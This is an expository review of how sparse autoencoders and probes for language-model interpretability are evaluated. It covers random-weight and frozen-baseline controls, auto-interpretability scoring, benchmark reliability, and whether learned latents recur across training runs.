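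Researchers commonly judge an SAE's reconstructions by explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that reconstruction alone proves little, because an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly by activating one latent each time, and nobody would learn anything from it.

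The SAE's loss uses the network's activations but not its weights or predictions, so an SAE can find a direction in the activations that the network never uses.

### Writing and scoring descriptions

Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. For Pythia-6.9B, that makes 262,144 latents per layer, far too many for people to read, so researchers have a second language model describe them. A team at OpenAI developed this method, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains its first step. The second model, called the explainer, receives passages of text with a unit's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the unit responds to. The auto-interpretability score, which has several versions, then measures how well this description predicts where the unit is active in other text.

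In simulation scoring, a language model gets only a latent's description and predicts the latent's activation on every token of a new passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on random passages alone than on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the latent most, although SAE latents still beat the baselines on both.

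Detection scoring takes less compute. A language model gets the description and a shuffled set of passages, and it picks out the ones that should activate the latent. The research group EleutherAI draws the activating passages from the whole range of activation strengths, because a description may fit the strongest cases and miss the weak ones. SAEBench uses 4 activating passages and 10 random ones and reports the accuracy. A model that picked no passages would be right on 10 of the 14, or 71%, so an accuracy of 75% in that setting is only slightly better than picking none.

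Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, which tests a latent's description on individual tokens instead of whole passages. A language model is given the description and passages with some tokens marked, and it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent is active. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

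All three scores compare a description with a pattern of activity over text, so they don't measure whether training contributed to that pattern.

### Two early controls

Researchers have checked SAEs against random weights since the method became popular. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a single-layer transformer and, for comparison, on a copy with random weights. Their interpretability scores distinguished the two. Many latents from the random copy responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them. The team concluded that training gives a network's activations more structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

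In 2024 Karvonen, working with another team, found the same kind of gap in models trained on chess games, where SAEs on the trained model did considerably better than SAEs on a random one. Chess suits this test because researchers know the correct features, which are facts about the board. It is also an easy case for the trained model, because no single move gives the board position. A network has to compute it, and random weights won't do that. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because the sparse structure of text may already line up with meaning, as with the token "vegetables", which stands for a concept before any network processes it.

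### Five versions of one model

Heap and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text, with $k = 32$ latents active per token. From each SAE, they drew 100 latents at random and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, write and score a description of each latent.

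They did this for five variants of each model. In the two "re-randomized" variants, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance. This keeps the weights' overall scale but removes everything else they learned in training. The step 0 variant uses Pythia's published weights from before training. The control keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurs. The word "small" then has a different embedding each time it appears, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

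Heap and colleagues show the aggregate scores as curves. Papernotes, a website that summarizes research papers, lists these areas for fuzzing on Pythia-6.9B:

| Variant | Weights | Token embeddings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, trained scale | Trained | 0.87 |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, trained scale | Random, fixed for each token | 0.87 |
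| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, fixed for each token | 0.88 |
| Control | Trained | New noise at each occurrence | 0.50 |

By these figures the random networks did better than the trained one. The sample latents that Heap and colleagues print for Pythia-6.9B, two per layer, show the same result in the deep layers but the opposite in the early ones. Over the four earliest of the eight layers with SAEs, the average AUROC is 0.92 for the trained model and 0.81 for step 0. Over the four deepest, it is 0.79 for the trained model and 0.87 for step 0. Sixteen latents per variant is a small sample, but the trained model's drop agrees with their remark that its scores fall in later layers.

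The results for small models were closer to what Bricken and colleagues had found. According to Papernotes, the trained version of Pythia-70M had a clear lead over its random versions, and the gap closed as the models grew. But Heap and colleagues describe the curves as similar even at 70 million parameters, so the lead may not have been large.

The number of latents may explain part of this trend. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. At 64 latents per dimension, an SAE for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, too few for each token to have its own, while an SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about five per token. With that many, an SAE trained on a random network can fill up with single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe.

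The other quality measures differed only slightly between the trained and random versions. Explained variance was much lower for the control but broadly similar for the other versions. The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, especially in the size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues think this is because re-randomization preserves the scale of the weights, which changes during training. If so, these measures partly reflect weight scale.

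The result held when the researchers trained SAEs for two of the models on a billion tokens, and when they varied $k$ and the number of latents on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B, they also trained a deliberately poor SAE with only two latents per dimension and $k = 4$. It explained clearly less variance than the full-sized SAEs but had a similar auto-interpretability score, which is stronger evidence against the score than against SAEs.

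### Latents for words and latents for ideas

Heap and colleagues suspected that the scores missed a qualitative difference, so they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. For the passages that activate a latent most, they computed the share of its total activation that falls on each token type, then took the entropy of these shares. The efficient version of the parameter randomization test applies the same measure to maps. Entropy is zero for a latent that responds only to "vegetables" and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. The published values seem to be on a compressed scale, since even the noise-fed control reaches only about 0.6, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

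Entropy rose with depth in the trained model but stayed low at every layer in the random ones. Among the sixteen printed latents from the trained Pythia-6.9B, entropy averages 0.14 over the earlier layers and 0.52 over the deeper ones. One of these latents, at layer 16, is described as relating to death, mourning and memorials and has an entropy of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.87. For the sixteen latents from step 0, the averages are 0.08 and 0.09, and none has an entropy above 0.16.

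Latents in the control also have high entropy, but they respond to a jumble of tokens and their descriptions perform at chance. High entropy is therefore a useful sign only when the score is also high, which means that one description covers the many different words a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues found such latents only in the trained model. In the random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description did.

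The printed examples also suggest why a trained model can score lower. One latent at layer 28 is active on a fragment of "Procter" in passages about Procter & Gamble. The explainer described it as responding to short character sequences that look like word fragments. A person who read the passages would have written a better description, and the poor one lowered the latent's AUROC to 0.71.

A latent can also get a high fuzzing score when its description doesn't match the text that activates it. One latent from a re-randomized model is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude", but in the printed passages it is active on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Its AUROC is 0.95. Another, with an AUROC of 0.94, is described as responding to places where people gather, sometimes for children, but is active on the name "Ethel". One possible reason is that the scoring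 model sees several passages at a time and can detect that the same fragment keeps getting marked, regardless of the description. If so, fuzzing scores partly measure how repetitive a latent's activations are.

### Preserving sparse structure or creating it

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why activations in a random network look sparse. Text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may amplify or even create such structure.

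Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose that a list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them near zero, produces an activation by way of a matrix $D$ whose columns are the features' directions, plus a little normal noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(Dz,\ \Sigma) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx \sim \mathcal{N}(WDz,\ W\Sigma W^T)$$

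The result has the same form, with the same strengths in $z$ but new directions. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ moves the three directions to $(1, 0)$, $(1.23, 0.87)$ and $(-2.23, -0.87)$. An SAE trained on the new activations would learn these three directions and find the same features.

Layers also contain nonlinear functions, so the researchers turned to simulation. They generated 256-dimensional activations from 512 known features, with about five active at a time, and confirmed that an SAE could recover the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. They then passed the activations through a randomly initialized two-layer perceptron and trained SAEs on the outputs. For comparison, they repeated this with normally distributed noise that had the same mean and spread. They estimated how much sparse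 structure the data had from the sparsity an SAE could reach at a given explained variance.

Before the random perceptron, the data with real features allowed much sparser reconstructions than the noise did. After it, the two were almost equally sparse, so a random network can make even pure noise look as if it had sparse features. The researchers then tested GloVe vectors, an older set of word embeddings in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. Their reconstructions were only somewhat sparser than those of matched noise, and both became sparser after the random perceptron.

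Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in real transformers, but their control suggests that amplification can't account for the interpretability scores. Sparse structure made from noise would let an SAE reconstruct activations with few latents, but those latents would have no stable connection to words, so no description would predict when they activate. The scores depend on each token having the same embedding every time it appears. The model with random embeddings meets this condition, and it scored as well as the model with trained embeddings.

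The residual stream probably helps too. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a token's embedding can remain readable many layers later even if every update is random. Binder and colleagues found the same effect for skip connections in image networks.

### How other researchers replied

SAE researchers, including Karvonen, soon replied that the result was valid but that the scoring pipeline partly explained it. A latent that responds to one token is the easiest to describe, since "active on this token" is a complete and testable hypothesis, so an average over latents gives full credit for the least interesting ones. Some added that SAE research had used random-weight controls since 2023, and that reading a random model's latents would show how much poorer they were than a trained model's.

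These replies narrow what the finding counts against without refuting it. In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs provide "limited insights into the computational structure" a model has learned. They retitled the paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for ICLR 2026, and in the new version they state that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They claim instead that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

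The average scores miss one difference between trained and randomly initialized transformers, which appears when researchers train several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high detection scores for a randomly initialized GPT-2, but the latents did not recur from one SAE to the next. Recurrence would be an easy extra check, though it wouldn't show that the model uses a latent, since anything reliably present in the text could also recur.

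The scores also depend on how the evaluation is run. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the scoring text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and compared the effect with that of changing the SAE. The pipeline factors accounted for most of the variation in scores. A difference of a few hundredths between two SAEs, or between a trained and a random model, is therefore hard to interpret.

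Auto-interpretability scores are still used as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a transformer in which only a few neurons are active at a time. It reports a detection-type score of 0.866 for these neurons, compared with 0.605 for a dense model that predicts text equally well. The gap is large, since chance is 0.5. But limiting how many neurons can be active might raise the score even without training. Scoring a randomly initialized copy of the sparse model would show by how much.

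The broadest objection is that the features may reflect the data. Activations depend on the input text, so an SAE trained on them will find regularities in the text whether or not the network uses them. This is also true of trained models. A latent for "vegetables" in a trained model may exist because the word is in the input and the residual stream carries it along. Testing whether the model uses the latent requires changing it and observing the model's output.

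### Comparison with the saliency result

Adebayo et al. (2018) and Heap et al. (2025) both replaced a network's weights with random numbers while keeping its architecture and inputs. Adebayo et al. did this layer by layer. Heap et al. randomized all the layers at once, so their results don't show how much training a network needs before its latents become more abstract. They trained their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as usual, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained model and fixes parts of the SAE at random values.

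A saliency method is a fixed formula, so the 2018 team could apply it to two networks and compare the maps for the same photograph. An SAE has to be trained again for each network and fits whatever structure the new activations have, so latent 10,058 of one SAE has no counterpart in another. Heap and colleagues therefore compared averages over 100 latents, which can agree even when the latents are quite different. Guided backpropagation's output stayed the same, whereas the SAE outputs changed from latents about funerals and Procter & Gamble to latents for single words, and only the score stayed the same.

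So the failure is more a reason to doubt the auto-interpretability score as evidence of learning than a reason to doubt SAEs. The SAE's description of the random network is accurate, because that network's activations do encode which word is present. Yona and Greenfeld made the same point about images, arguing that the correct map for an untrained network may also outline the digit.

The noise-fed control, which the 2018 tests lacked, keeps the learned weights but replaces the text with noise, and the score falls to chance. Randomizing the weights while keeping the text hardly lowers the score and sometimes raises it. The score therefore depends much more on consistent input than on anything the model learned.

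Eight of the sixteen printed latents from the trained Pythia-6.9B have an AUROC above 0.85, and so do eight of the sixteen from the untrained model at step 0. By Bayes' rule, learning that a latent in this small sample scored above 0.85 would not change the odds that it came from the trained model. Entropy is more informative, since ten of the trained model's latents have an entropy above 0.2 and none of the untrained model's do.

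An auditor searching an SAE for worrying concepts usually starts with the descriptions of its latents. The description of one latent from a re-randomized Pythia-6.9B refers to people or entities with authority over something, so the latent would seem relevant in a search for signs that a model represents power or control. But the passages that activate it most share the string "Stark", in mentions of Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark.

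## 2026: partly random autoencoders on trained models

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reversed Heap and colleagues' design in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the trained language model but held part of the SAE at or near random values while the rest trained. Comparing a normal SAE with one of these "frozen baselines" shows how much of a score depends on full training. If SAEs are useful because training finds the right directions, a normal SAE should clearly beat one whose directions are random.

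### Good reconstruction without the right features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active, matching the true number of features and their sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

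In the more realistic version, the features ranged from active in 1 activation out of 16 to active in 1 out of 300,000. The researchers tried four architectures: TopK; BatchTopK, which keeps an average of $k$ latents active per token across a batch; JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of latents. Explained variance was about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%. BatchTopK found 297 features and JumpReLU 225, nearly all of them among the most common.

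When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

Explained variance can be high when recovery is low for two reasons. First, the feature frequencies are so uneven that the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain most of the variance without learning the rest. Second, a large set of random directions can already approximate most activations. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best one for a given activation has a cosine of about 0.35 with it and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat the search 20 times, only about $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$ is left. An SAE's encoder can't search this carefully because it chooses its latents in a single step, but the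 calculation shows that a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a more formal reason why SAEs favour common features. It proves that, for well-behaved data, a dictionary with too few latents still recovers any feature that is sufficiently more common than all the features beyond the dictionary's size put together. This guarantee doesn't cover rare features, and a concept a safety auditor worries about may well be rare.

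TopK's success counts against a general claim that SAEs fail. Korznikov and colleagues dismiss it as an artifact of the simplified data, because frozen versions of TopK did nearly as well as the trained version on a real language model. This argument is weak because they also maintain that the usual scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, so similar scores can't show that TopK has missed them.

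Other artificial data better supports their conclusion. On a dataset with 12,000 known features in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), the older ReLU architecture matched the true directions best, scoring 0.55 out of 1, while TopK scored 0.05. Their reconstructions were almost equally good (0.44 and 0.41). On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are related to one another, TopK was again the best of the four. So the best architecture depends on how the researchers built the data, but in each case SAEs with similar reconstructions differed widely in how many true features they found.

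### Three ways to freeze an SAE

For the tests on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, from Google, and Llama-3-8B, from Meta. They trained SAEs with 73,728 and 131,072 latents on 500 million tokens of web text, and compared them with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder fixes each latent's direction at a random vector. The encoder still learns when the latent should be active.
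- The frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the latent's threshold and its decoder direction.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and lets them move, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They compared the SAEs on explained variance and three other measures. For the auto-interpretability score, they used GPT-4o-mini to test 200 latents on 100 passages each. Half of the passages activated the latent, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing picks the one or five latents whose activity best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a simple classifier on them. Guessing again scores 0.5.

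RAVEL tests causal editing. The researchers replace some of the latents' values for a sentence about Paris with those from a sentence about Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active per token:

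| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

### Testing the headline match

In the abstract, Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline reaches both the probing and editing scores. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.66 and 0.73.

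The strictly frozen versions also reconstruct much less well. With the JumpReLU architecture, explained variance is 0.58 for the frozen decoder and 0.60 for the frozen encoder, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. The frozen encoder also does badly on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some latents have sensible descriptions, such as "names of sports teams", but these examples were picked from its best latents.

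An edit that changes nothing scores $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, because it never alters the targeted fact and always preserves the others. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that floor and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it, so the frozen decoder is far from matching it. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. The gap is small at these layers probably because none of the SAEs can edit much.

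Each of these comparisons used three training runs per SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs, a real difference may not reach significance.

The strictly frozen SAEs come closest to the trained one on probing. This makes sense for the frozen decoder, because probing uses only the latents' activity, which comes from the trained encoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen encoder's score to the number of latents. Among tens of thousands of random ones, a few will happen to be more active on, say, French text. The fully trained language model probably helps too, because its activations already separate many kinds of text, and even a random direction can pick up some of that difference.

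### The soft-frozen decoder still learns

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, but it is not a case without learning. The rule that each direction must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point $r$ allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$ that training chooses. The result has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. So a soft-frozen latent can align with a learned direction about thirty times better than chance, and its encoder has no restrictions at all.

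Korznikov and colleagues argue mathematically that this baseline can't represent meaningful features, because the probability that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. This is correct if "within reach" means that a direction points exactly at the feature. The argument doesn't rule out a direction having a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, which their artificial-data test would have counted as a failure to recover it but which may well be enough for editing.

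They also tried stricter limits. If we add the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, which can't move at all, their results show what each bit of freedom is worth:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
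| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting the directions move a little raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and editing from 0.56 to 0.68. Most of the benefit of training the decoder therefore comes from a small learned part, which the soft-frozen baseline includes. Limiting this movement hardly changes probing scores, which supports the researchers' view that a good probing score doesn't validate the directions.

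An observation from ordinary training motivated this baseline. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. An SAE can therefore score well before its directions have moved far. This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that the small movements are meaningless.

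### From a verdict to a critique of the scores

The February abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 version concludes instead that current metrics "are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". It also reports that three of four architectures recovered 7 to 9% of the features, while the February version reported that SAEs recovered 9%. The baseline numbers didn't change.

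The newer conclusion fits the evidence better. A near-tie between a trained SAE and a frozen baseline on some score could mean that the trained SAE learned nothing useful or that the score is insensitive to what it learned. The results on artificial data support the first explanation for three architectures, but the results on real models don't distinguish between the two. Even the February version ended with the caveat that the work was not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm, much as Adebayo and colleagues had said about saliency methods in 2018.

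Korznikov and colleagues now propose the baselines as a routine check for new SAEs. The developer should train all three baselines on the same data as the SAE, compare them on the same scores used to show the SAE's merit, repeat the training from several random starts, and report the gap on each score rather than a single pass or fail. Reporting the gaps separately matters most because the baselines perform so differently on probing and on editing.

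### Broken autoencoders as a test of the benchmarks

If the scores are the weak point, we can test them on SAEs that are known to be bad. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this in May for six of the benchmarks in SAEBench, including auto-interpretability, RAVEL, sparse probing, and sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

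The other two switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are switched off. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for recognizing one profession and checks whether this harms recognition of that profession more than recognition of the others.

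Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and made two broken copies. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so a latent that is active on French text still activates on it but adds some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random numbers and set the threshold so that about as many latents were active as before.

| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
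|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The shuffled SAE scored the same as the original on three of the six benchmarks, because those three measure only when a latent is active and don't depend on the decoder. High scores on them therefore don't show that a latent's direction is reliable for steering or editing a model. This also explains part of the February result, since a frozen decoder can do well on any benchmark that doesn't test the decoder.

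The fully random SAE scored below the original on all six, which is somewhat reassuring about SAEs. The TPP gap is the least certain, because repeated runs of the original varied by 0.029. But a random SAE still classified text correctly about 74% of the time from five latents, and without this comparison a developer could easily mistake 0.74 for the result of a mediocre but working SAE. The random SAE's auto-interpretability score of 0.694 is just under the 71% that a judge would get in SAEBench's standard setting by never picking any passage, so the original's 0.790 is not far above that baseline.

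RAVEL, SCR and TPP scores did change when the decoder was shuffled, but Chanin found that SCR and TPP are unreliable in other ways. When he switched off the 500 most relevant latents, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, he built a perfect SAE that contained the true directions, and SCR at its usual setting ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. RAVEL is the only one of the six whose score changed with the shuffled decoder and that showed no such defect in the audit. However, SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin couldn't check it against known features because it needs a real language model.

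Chanin also measured how much a score changes when the same SAE is run through the same benchmark with a different random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation over five such runs, two single scores must differ by more than about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. For one-latent probing, $s$ was 0.009, which gives a threshold of 0.035. The gap on this measure between Korznikov and colleagues' best baseline and the trained SAE is smaller, at 0.03. For auto-interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 would be significant, at least in Chanin's setup.

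Small differences between similar SAEs are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

### Whether the same latents come back

Reproducibility is another check that doesn't need known features. If an SAE finds features that are really in the model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find many of the same ones. Paulo and Belrose, whose result Chanin cites, found that only about 30% of latents recurred. In *Position* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues argued that researchers should treat this consistency as an essential criterion, and that suitable choices, such as using TopK SAEs, can make it high.

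A measure of recurrence also needs a null model. A common measure matches each latent in one SAE to the most similar direction in the other and averages the cosines of these matches. Two sets of random directions score above zero, because each match is the best of many. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, but the best of 73,728 has about 0.09. The best match is closer in spaces with fewer dimensions.

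In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived this baseline from the statistics of random unit vectors and confirmed it to within 0.03%. It is about 0.30 for a small transformer with 128 dimensions trained on modular arithmetic. The SAEs' reconstructions stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, and at that point their latents matched no better than random directions. Agreement kept rising for more than a thousand passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. On a larger Pythia model, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level with enough training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports the same delay, with agreement still within 1.5% of the random level when reconstruction seemed to have converged.

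This fits Korznikov and colleagues' observation that decoder directions stay near their random start while reconstruction improves. Two SAEs whose decoder directions have barely moved from different random starts can't have many similar latents. If a developer stops training once reconstruction looks good, the SAE's latents may mostly reflect its random start.

The choice of null model affects how impressive a result looks. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), a study of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, matched latents from different runs had an average cosine of 0.724, compared with 0.034 for the random baseline. Some of that gap comes from the matching, because the real latents were paired by similarity and the baseline latents at random. More persuasively, the two latents in 77% of matched pairs shared at least two of their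 three main clinical variables, compared with 1.2% at random.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even with little training data, reconstruction and sparse probing results were close to the reference, but the latents were not. They paired latents one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder directions each matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%.

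On a looser criterion, which required only that the encoder and decoder point to the same partner, 67% of the BatchTopK latents already had a counterpart at 5 million tokens. That figure probably overstates what the SAEs learned. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Some of the agreement may therefore be left over from the shared start, and a baseline of independent random directions wouldn't reveal this. In the third pair, a latent for medical words matched one for mathematical expressions and code, which shows how loose the criterion is.

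A latent that doesn't recur across SAEs may still reflect real structure in the model. Suppose a model represents something in a plane, with no preferred directions inside it. One SAE might describe the plane with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another with $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The highest cosine between a direction from one SAE and a direction from the other is only 0.71, although both SAEs have found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Individually, unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and they mostly responded to rare surface features of the text. As groups, they covered similar low-dimensional subspaces from one SAE to the next. The latents that did recur carried most of the useful signal. Researchers who want to label and edit single latents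 should therefore prefer the stable ones, but a claim about a whole subspace may hold even if the latents in it don't recur.

Even within a single SAE, a latent may not respond consistently to the same meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether latents that were active on the original stayed active. Common latents in their TopK SAEs for GPT-2 nearly always did. Rare latents stayed active 65% of the time with 32 active latents per token, but only 50% of the time with 128, even though reconstruction improved. Many rare latents only just make it into the top $k$, so a small change in wording can push them out. With 128 active latents per token, an auditor who relied on a rare latent to flag a dangerous request would miss about half of the rephrased versions.

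## 2019 to 2026: the same kind of test applied to other interpretability tools

Besides using saliency maps and SAEs, an auditor might train a classifier on a model's activations, search the activations for a variable the model may compute, or have a language model describe the activations in words. Most of these tools involve some training of their own, so a good result may depend little on the network under study. Researchers have since built null models for these tools, and some tools did much better than others.

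### Probes and random labels

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a network's input from its activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using only the activations, the activations seem to contain information about part of speech. But a flexible probe could also learn the distinction by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much of a probe's success might come from this learning.

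Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Unlike the label randomization test, this test retrains only the probe, not the network.

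| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it also memorizes nearly all the random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think this may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorizing easier.

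Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probes and takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a random tag depends only on the word, which the activations do contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe, which works by prompting the model, got 74.48% of the random tags right. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

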